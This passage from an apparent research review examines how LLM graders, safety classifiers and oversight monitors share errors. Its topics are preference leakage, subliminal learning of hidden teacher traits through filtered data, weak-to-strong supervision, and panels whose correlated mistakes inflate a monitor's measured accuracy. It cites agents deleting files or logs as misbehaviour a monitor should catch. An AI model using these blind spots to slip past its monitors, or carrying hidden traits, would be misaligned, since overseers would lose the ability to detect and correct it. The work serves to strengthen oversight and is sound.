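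Without the extra weight on easy questions, those correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.03. Differences in accuracy may also explain part of the result, because approvals of a weaker model's answers will be wrong more often even if the grader treats every model alike. Kuai and colleagues list shared pretraining data, training on other models' outputs and similar alignment methods as possible causes, but say their analysis can't identify which is responsible.

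The evidence on human feedback is similar. Developers use people's choices between answers to train reward models, which then score a language model's answers during its training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset. Some superficial features were more common in the answers people preferred, and the reward models often relied on those features more than people did. The dataset is a likely source of the bias, but since all four models learned from it, the comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved with different feedback.

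### Preference leakage

The most extensive training experiments concern graders that favour their own students. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias in its title as a grader's preference for student models trained on text written by the grader or a related model. The paper distinguishes three ways in which the model that writes the training data can be related to the grader. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through further training of that model or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family.

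Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They used base models because instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's text. The resulting student models then answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks on which a grader picks the better of two answers.

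To measure the bias, let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the grader, where student i learned from model i. The relative advantage that a student gets from its own teacher is

advantage of i = (W(i, i) − A) / A, where A is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j)

The preference leakage score averages this figure over the two students in a pair. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each grader picks its own student about 62% of the time.

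| Pair of teachers, also used as graders | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far two graders differ, so if both favored the same features in an answer, it would be zero however strong that preference was. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 were fair.

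Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and grader, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between data generator and grader | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

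In the inheritance experiments, a Mistral model that had learned from the grader wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. Nearly all of the bias remained after this extra step. In the family comparisons, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but other models from the same companies graded. The graders were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the "same series" case, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the "different series" case. The last two are also weaker graders, so the drop to 2.8% may partly reflect noisier grading.

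The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The bias also depended on how the student learned. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers and the student trained on those choices, and −2.7% when the student was not trained and only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt.

Li and colleagues also used answers that people had already compared, because a preference is not necessarily an error. They took GPT-4 as the grader and chose pairs in which one answer came from a student model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, with a gap of 17.8 points between the two rates. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a held-out set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

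Preference leakage is harder to detect than self-preference because a student has a different name from its teacher and often a different developer, who may not disclose what the student learned from. Graders correctly judged whether an answer came from their own student only 41% to 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. But a small text classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time, so the teachers had left recognisable traces. In a later run with a newer Gemini grader, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

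The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and larger on writing and programming. A monitor that checks whether an agent deleted a file should therefore be less affected by it than one that rates how serious the deletion was.

### Later tests of related graders

A grader can look biased towards its own model family when that family's answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four open-weight families compare answers in 9,312 trials, with no model grading its own text. Qwen seemed heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4) when bias was measured by how much more each grader favoured its own family than the others, but Qwen's answers were better. The researchers also measured how much more support the same answers got from a grader of their own family than from other graders. This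 difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and between 3.4 and 8.4 points for all four families. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The graders assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect. Awuni and colleagues describe this only as an association.

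*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, also uses human labels, with six unrelated graders as controls. Most graders favoured models from their own family more than either the human labellers or the control graders did.

The model that writes a test set can also affect which grader ranks highest. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 graders on pairs of conversations written by GPT-5.5, then repeated the test with pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other graders' ranks changed little, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A developer who has one candidate monitor write the validation transcripts may therefore give that candidate an advantage, even if it doesn't label them.

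One test found no consistent effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's writing, the researchers expected the scores it gave to rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the small models trained on more examples. Of 14 comparisons, 3 moved clearly in that direction and 6 in the opposite one, and no measure showed the expected change for both models. However, every model tested had learned from at least 1,000 of Claude's examples, which may already have been enough to pass on its style. A model trained on examples from another company's model would have been a better comparison.

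### Graders and classifiers trained on a stronger model's labels

Developers often train a small grader or safety classifier to reproduce a stronger model's verdicts, a process called distillation. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), warns that such a grader inherits its teacher's biases, including a preference for longer answers. This is widely believed, but few experiments have tested it against labels produced without the teacher.

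da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, did use separate labels. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled about 97,000 prompts, and six much smaller students learned from its labels. The researchers tested teacher and students on 6,361 other prompts that the teacher had never labelled.

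| Model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 77.1% | 10.3% |

DistilBERT caught more harmful prompts than its teacher, but it also blocked twice as many harmless ones, so its higher catch rate may only reflect a greater tendency to flag prompts of any kind. The Qwen student's false alarm rate was lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

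The teacher made some consistent errors. It often failed to flag personal information, so the researchers added the missing label to 1,711 examples. It also labeled as safe about 240 prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests. Correcting these labels made little difference to one small student's overall scores, but the corrections affected under 3% of its training data, and a consistent error of that size would barely affect overall scores.

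The teacher and students were also weak in the same three categories: sensitive information, harmful advice and non-violent crime. The students may have copied the teacher's mistakes, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues think poorly defined categories are the more likely cause. The teacher missed 1,520 harmful prompts and the Qwen student missed 1,683, but the researchers did not report how many of these were the same prompts. The same information is missing for the third route in the table. Six students of one teacher would be ideal for measuring whether models that learn from a common source make the same errors, but this measurement requires comparing their mistakes prompt by prompt.

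Other work suggests that student models approach the accuracy of the reference model they learn from. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained corrections for safety classifiers on a reference labeller's verdicts, then scored the corrected classifiers against human labels. The reference agreed with the human labels on 92% of cases in one dataset and 93% in another. In 48 of the 50 runs where a classifier started some distance from the reference's accuracy, correction moved it closer.

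*Protect* (2025) describes the training of a set of safety classifiers in which a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels. According to the paper, most of the changes corrected false alarms, but wherever the teacher was wrong, the classifiers learned its error.

Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. In the experiments with separate graders mentioned earlier, a small ranking model trained on a larger model's scores beat the larger model by 0.194 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that the small model lacked the capacity to learn its teacher's quirks. That explanation works best for random errors. A student tends to average these out because nothing in the input predicts them, but it can learn a consistent error as easily as anything else. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) supports this distinction with a theoretical result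 that a student trained to match a biased teacher directly can remain a fixed distance from the best possible student, even if the teacher is better than any student could be.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows that removing suspicious examples from the training data can fail to prevent inherited errors. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

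Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model. They explain mathematically that when two models begin with the same weights, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

Later work has mostly confirmed that a common base model matters, at least for number lists. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model learned from the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

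The effect extends beyond preferences to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model counted letters better after training on those answers, though still far less accurately than the teacher. A Nemotron student, which had a different base, reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control.

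However, a student can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models with known training histories and compared students with controls that had learned from a neutral model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both initial weights and the order of the training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

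Tang and colleagues got a different result when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and having a common base did not consistently help. They also cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. Those findings are relevant to graders because graders learn from written verdicts and explanations far more often than from lists of numbers.

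Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and that it generally vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it after updating all the weights of a small Pythia model. None of these experiments tested whether a mistake in grading can spread this way, but they show that a developer can't assume two models are independent just because the data passing between them looked harmless.

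### The grader as a hidden solver

Whatever route gives two models the same gap in knowledge, there is a simple account of how the gap turns into a grading error. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose that a grader without a reference answer in effect solves the problem itself and accepts an answer if it matches its own. It therefore accepts a correct answer only when it would have found that answer. Let c be the probability that it solves the problem and ρ the probability that, given a wrong answer, it arrives at the same wrong answer. Then

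AUC = ½ (1 + c − ρ)

AUC is the probability that the grader scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If there are k possible answers and the grader's mistakes fall evenly and independently on the wrong ones, ρ is (1 − c)/(k − 1), which gives

AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

The grader can then beat chance only if c is greater than 1/k, meaning that it solves the problem more often than random guessing would. With four options and a 70% chance of solving the problem, it accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.80. If instead all its mistakes matched the ones it was grading, it would accept 30% of wrong answers and its AUC would fall to 0.70. The formula therefore gives the maximum AUC, and correlated errors and random noise both lower the actual value.

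If a question has only two possible answers, the grader detects an error exactly when it would have answered correctly itself. A reference model with the same knowledge gap will accept the same wrong answers.

To test the formula, Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how often two Claude models solved problems and how well they graded answers to them.

| Task | Grader | Problems solved | Predicted maximum AUC | Observed AUC |
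|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The maximum held in four of the five cases. For mathematics and factual questions, the researchers compared correct and wrong answers to the same question, because a grader could otherwise beat chance just by giving higher scores on easy questions. GPQA-Diamond had only one answer per question, which made this comparison impossible and may explain the exception.

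Four results below a maximum are fairly weak support, since a grader that guessed at random would also score below it. Results from four other graders are more informative. On GPQA-Diamond, three small models solved between 26% and 42% of the questions and graded at about chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% and reached 0.76. On factual questions, though, two of the small models did better than the formula allows. Qwen-7B, for example, solved 33%, which implies a maximum of 0.67, but had an AUC of 0.77. The missing correction for difficulty could explain the excess, since it lowered AUC by 0.12 to 0.19 for the Claude graders on factual questions. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) also reports that models which write better answers tend to be better at choosing between answers, although the strength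 of this relationship varied between models.

Published benchmark scores can overstate the ability that matters here. Sonnet was right on 84% of the GPQA-Diamond questions for which it finished an answer, but on only 62.6% of the full set. Chen, Wei and colleagues also make clear that the account covers only problems with a single right answer and a grader that has no marking guide or outside evidence. Some answers are much easier to check than to find, and a monitor can often see direct evidence of misbehaviour in a transcript, such as a command that deletes a log.

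A more capable model isn't necessarily better at a particular problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve four small programming tasks three times each, and checked their solutions with tests that neither model had seen. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. Haiku solved it every time and Opus only once, because Opus tended to treat ranges such as 1–2 and 3–4 as touching. Neither model ever solved a task that involved reading durations written as text. With only three attempts each, Haiku would come out at least this far ahead on the range task about 9% of the time even if both models had a two-in-three chance of solving it. But the test cost only pennies, so a developer could run a much larger version before choosing a reference model.

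### The missing experiment on training data

Almost no studies vary how much training data two models share and then count their common errors. Developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to run such experiments. When Li and colleagues looked for preference leakage on public leaderboards, they found few documented teacher-student pairs and could compare only three Vicuna models, which had learned from models in GPT-4's family. On average, the three ranked 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard graded by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes.

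Even public documentation of a model's training can be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a set of public models released as having different initial weights all had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

The models they used could nevertheless support a direct test. Some differ only in their pretraining text, others only in their initial weights or in the order of the data. Among OLMo models with different initial weights, animal preferences passed from teacher to student slightly more strongly when both had trained on the same text, with a median increase of 3.4 points compared with 2.5 when the text differed. That experiment measured what one model learned from another, but researchers could also give the same models a benchmark and count how often each pair fails on the same questions. These models have a billion parameters or fewer, however, and may not behave like the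 much larger ones that developers use as monitors.

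## Weak supervisors and the errors they share with stronger models

Distillation trains a small model on a stronger model's labels. Developers may also need to train strong models on labels from weaker supervisors, because people will eventually have to supervise models more capable than they are. A weak supervisor's labels contain errors, and the stronger model is much more likely to correct the ones it would not have made itself.

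### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels and have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
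3. Fine-tune a copy of the larger model on true labels. This "ceiling model" shows how well the student could have done.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling model's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

In one of their tests, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger model reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from true labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 42%. A smaller student had a higher PGR, 58%, but was only 60.7% accurate, because it could reach just 63.7% even with true labels. A student can therefore have a high PGR, meaning that it lost little by learning from weak labels, without being very accurate.

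The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, PGR was usually about 10%.

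Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for making confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### Students that copy their supervisors' errors

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments copied some errors, since their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Using true labels to stop training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 points on the chatbot replies.

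Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

To test whether the type of error matters, the researchers compared sets of weak labels with the same accuracy. In one test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly, and the student barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so copying was trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. When they also rewarded confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

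Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, derive a formula for how much of a supervisor's error a student inherits. It covers only errors caused by noise in the supervisor's own training labels. Suppose the supervisor uses d_w features, the student uses d_s, and the overlap between them amounts to d features. If the supervisor labels N examples, then

student's error / supervisor's error ≈ [d + (d_s/N)(d_w − d)] / d_w

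The student inherits all of the error in the shared features and averages out nearly all of the rest. With 100 supervisor features, 50 student features and 5,000 examples, the student inherits about 41% of the error if 40 features overlap and 11% if 10 do. In the paper's example of identifying a car's make, if the supervisor uses the body design and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes are effectively random noise to the student.

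### Complementary knowledge

Burns and colleagues attribute a student's gains to elicitation, in which weak labels identify the task and the student applies knowledge it already has. Goel and colleagues propose that students also gain from complementary knowledge, which the supervisor has and the student lacks.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" paired each of four supervisors, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of three students, with 7 to 9 billion. Students were trained on their supervisors' labels for 15 language tasks, making 180 runs in total. Before each run, the similarity between supervisor and student was measured with CAPA, the paper's chance-adjusted measure of agreement. Students gained more accuracy on tasks where the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and accuracy gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the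 accuracy gap between supervisor and student.

The lower figure is the better guide. A student that has not yet learned a task makes many nearly random errors, so it looks unlike its supervisor and has the most to gain. Similarity also varied mostly between tasks, and little between the 12 pairs on any one task, so the experiment is better evidence about which tasks benefit from weak labels than about which supervisor to choose for a given task. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

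To separate elicitation from complementary knowledge, they sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly. The shares in the table below follow from the average accuracies they report.

| Which model was right | Share of questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% |
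| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% |

On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the ceiling models reached 86.3%. But the supervisor, the ceiling model or both answered 89.2% of questions correctly, and Goel and colleagues regard that figure as the true ceiling. The students recovered about 46% of the gap to the ceiling models' accuracy and 33% of the gap to the higher ceiling.

The third row is their evidence for complementary knowledge, since the ceiling model got these questions wrong even after training on true labels. On the questions used for training, the equivalent figure was 59%, so students learned more from their supervisors than they could apply to new questions. Choosing a supervisor from another model family made little difference. Students answered 41.3% of these questions correctly with a supervisor from their own family and 42.5% with one from another.

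The students corrected most of the errors that only the supervisor made, but few of those that the ceiling model also made. Even the 12.2% in the last row may be mostly due to chance, because retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about 11% of its answers. Some of these questions may also have had wrong answer keys.

The supervisors repeated nearly four fifths of the ceiling models' errors (10.8 of 13.7 percentage points). A developer who used the ceiling models as a reference would have measured the supervisors' accuracy as 87%, when it was actually 79%.

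### Agreement as a way to choose a supervisor

A developer might choose the supervisor that agrees most with a stronger model, then use the supervisor's labels to train that model or a close relative. Close agreement means few questions fall in the middle two rows of the table. The student can then learn little from the labels, and most of the supervisor's remaining errors are ones the student is unlikely to correct.

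However, supervisors that agree more with a strong model are usually also more accurate, and their accuracy affects how well the student performs. Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with supervisor size on language tasks and chess. Goel and colleagues dropped three small supervisors from their analysis because, on some tasks, these were less accurate than the students and made the students worse.

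The rates in the table allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Let p_W be the supervisor's error rate, p_S the ceiling model's error rate and J the rate of errors they share. Multiplying each row's share of questions by the student's error rate on that row gives

student's error rate ≈ 0.03 + 0.25p_W + 0.55p_S + 0.05J

This predicts an average error rate of 16%, close to the 17.5% observed. By this estimate, an additional supervisor error matters about five times as much as an additional shared error. When two models of fixed accuracy share one more error, the student loses a good chance of correcting that error. This is partly offset because there is one fewer question that only the supervisor gets right, and the student gets most of those wrong.

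If training made full use of both models' knowledge, the student would fail only where both fail. Its error rate would be J, and the supervisor's accuracy would matter only insofar as it affected J. Shared errors should therefore become more important as training methods improve. The formula predicts that a student supervised by Monitor A from the earlier selection example would miss about 18 of the 100 harmful transcripts, and one supervised by Monitor B would miss 20. With ideal training, the student would miss 3 under Monitor A and 20 under Monitor B. These predictions assume that the rates in the table would stay the same with other supervisors, which nobody has tested.

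Agreement ranks candidates by p_W − 2J, so it rewards shared errors when it should slightly penalise them. This does little harm when the candidates differ widely in accuracy. J can't differ between two candidates by more than p_S, the strong model's total error rate, so agreement always ranks them correctly if their accuracies differ by more than 2p_S, or about 27 points with the ceiling models above. Smaller gaps are often enough, but when candidates are about equally accurate, agreement mostly measures shared errors and favours the supervisor from which the strong model can learn less.

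### Choosing and combining supervisors

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a similar result for students that learn by certain linear methods. In the simplest case, the student's error is a fixed minimum plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when its features can't represent the larger part of the supervisors' error, but rises to 6, above the supervisors' own, when they can.

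How well accuracy predicts a supervisor's value therefore depends on the pattern of its errors. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between accuracy and value was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All their experiments use synthetic data, so they leave open whether the same happens with real models.

They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can identify the best supervisor in general. They describe two supervisors whose labels fit two different versions of the truth equally well. In one version, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels is worse than that supervisor, and a student trained on the second's is better. In the other, the results are reversed.

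A small number of true labels can be enough to choose how to weight the supervisors. With m supervisors and n true labels, the extra error from imperfect weighting is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student.

Combining supervisors can help even without a way to identify the best one. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was 2 to 3 points more accurate on three question sets when it learned from several weak models instead of one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method that adjusts each supervisor's weight while the student trains. But if every supervisor makes the same error on a question, a weighted average of their labels will contain that error.

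Other methods select individual labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate which weak labels are correct, partly because confidently wrong labels can severely disrupt training when the test data differ from the training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This should remove labels on which the student has low confidence, but would probably keep errors that the student and supervisor both make with high confidence.

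### From simulated supervisors to people

Small models may be poor substitutes for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because future models, trained on human text, may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. In their experiments, PGR fell almost to zero when the student could trivially copy its supervisor. The student models had also probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, whereas future models may have abilities that no human text demonstrates.

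The simulations may be too pessimistic in another respect. The supervisors and students in the GPT-4 family had the same general architecture and pretraining data, so they may have shared more errors than a person and a model would.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compared small-model supervisors with people working under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, which the researchers used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other workers had up to a minute to choose the better of two answers. The researchers used these choices either to adjust the model directly with DPO, a standard method, or to replace weak training answers with better ones from the model and then retrain it.

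When small models supplied both the answers and the choices, DPO gave little or no improvement, while replacing answers helped consistently. The results with people were most like simulations with unreliable answers but reliable choices. This suggests that hurried people compare answers more reliably than the small models used to simulate them, at least on these fairly simple tasks.

One worker, asked to explain "random forest", described a forest missing from maps. The trained model correctly described a machine learning method, and a worker chose its answer to replace the human one. The model could correct this error because it did not share it. Workers preferred the model's answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions.

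Ye and colleagues caution that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make when a task is beyond them. A hurried person's errors are probably more random than those of someone who misunderstands the task, and so easier for a student model to ignore. GPT-4o also graded the final models in the human study, so some of the measured improvement may reflect its preferences.

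## Remedies that add or compare models

The usual advice for avoiding shared errors is to use several graders from different model families and let them vote. It relies on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785: if every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added. If nine independent graders were each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, their majority vote would be right on 90%. Graders from different families don't err independently, so the benefit of a panel depends on how much of their error they share.

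### Effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI, the main dataset, a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Kohli also used 1,000 items each from SNLI and AlphaNLI, two similar datasets with 100 human labels per item, and from RewardBench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

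On MNLI, the errors of two graders had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli converted this into effective votes with a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys, where interviewing nine people from one village tells a researcher less than interviewing nine people from different places:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

Here k is the number of graders and ρ̄ is the average error correlation between pairs. For this panel the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, so the average of the nine verdicts is about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. Five of the graders provide 1.96 effective votes, and at this correlation adding more graders could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Nine graders would provide five effective votes only if the average correlation fell to 0.1.

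| | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single grader | Predicted for independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated a panel of graders that made each model's usual mistakes, but independently of one another. The real panel scored 7 to 22 points below the simulated one. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand.

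Unanimous verdicts were also often wrong. All nine graders gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% expected from independent graders. Keeping only the unanimous labels would therefore discard two thirds of the data and still leave one label in eleven wrong.

How difficult people find the items explains little of this. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which the human labellers agreed closely, moderately or hardly at all, and this accounted for only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. When Kohli shuffled each grader's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Kohli's measure of difficulty comes from people, so it avoids the problem that Jo and colleagues found in estimates based on the models' own results. But some items may be easy for people and hard for every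 model, and this measure would count them as easy.

Some of the shared error on MNLI could be a difference in standards, because the graders may apply "contradiction" more broadly than the human labellers did. When all nine graders were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although the labellers chose it for only 16.5% of items. This can't be the whole explanation, because RewardBench has definite right answers and gave the fewest effective votes.

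Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three human-labelled datasets. This comparison favours people somewhat because their own majority defines the right answer, but it still suggests that a few human labellers add more independent information than a much larger number of models.

Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the temperature did not increase the panel's effective number of votes, which stayed at about 2.2. Asking the graders to reason step by step before answering reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

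Limiting the panel to one grader per family did not make the graders' errors independent either. A panel of the most accurate grader from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. The better models made more similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues had found on benchmarks. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Removing Gemini, a grader of average accuracy, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, probably because Gemini had been adding a vote for mistakes that Claude and GPT-4o also made.

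### The earlier case for panels

Verga and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). According to Kohli's summary, they found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large graders on six datasets. Kohli attributes the difference to their choice of baseline, the average individual grader, which a panel can easily beat without beating its best member.

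Both patterns appear in Kohli's data. The nine graders averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points higher than a grader picked at random would score on average. The best grader on MNLI was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model that few developers would have picked by reputation, and the best on SNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labels and can't tell which grader is best. But a few hundred labels should usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the 6.5 points between the best grader and the panel on SNLI. Running one grader also costs much less than running nine.

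### A panel as the reference

A developer can also use a panel of models as the reference when validating a monitor. The panel's majority verdict will usually be more accurate than the verdict of one typical model. However, the panel is wrong when most of its members make the same error, and a monitor built in a similar way is likely to make that error too.

In the earlier example of universal failure, every model fails on the same 5% of cases, and each also fails independently on 20% of the rest. If the verdicts are yes or no, a monitor of this kind is right 76% of the time. Its apparent accuracy depends on the reference:

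| Reference | Reference's accuracy | Share of its errors the monitor repeats | Monitor's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One similar model | 76.0% | 37% | 69.6% |
| Majority of nine | 93.1% | 78% | 79.9% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 95.0% | 100% | 81.0% |

The panel of nine is a far better reference than the single model, but replacing the single model with the panel turns an underestimate of 6.4 points into an overestimate of 3.9. Adding more graders raises the overestimate towards 5 points. A developer would probably take the higher score as good news, because both the reference and the agreement had improved.

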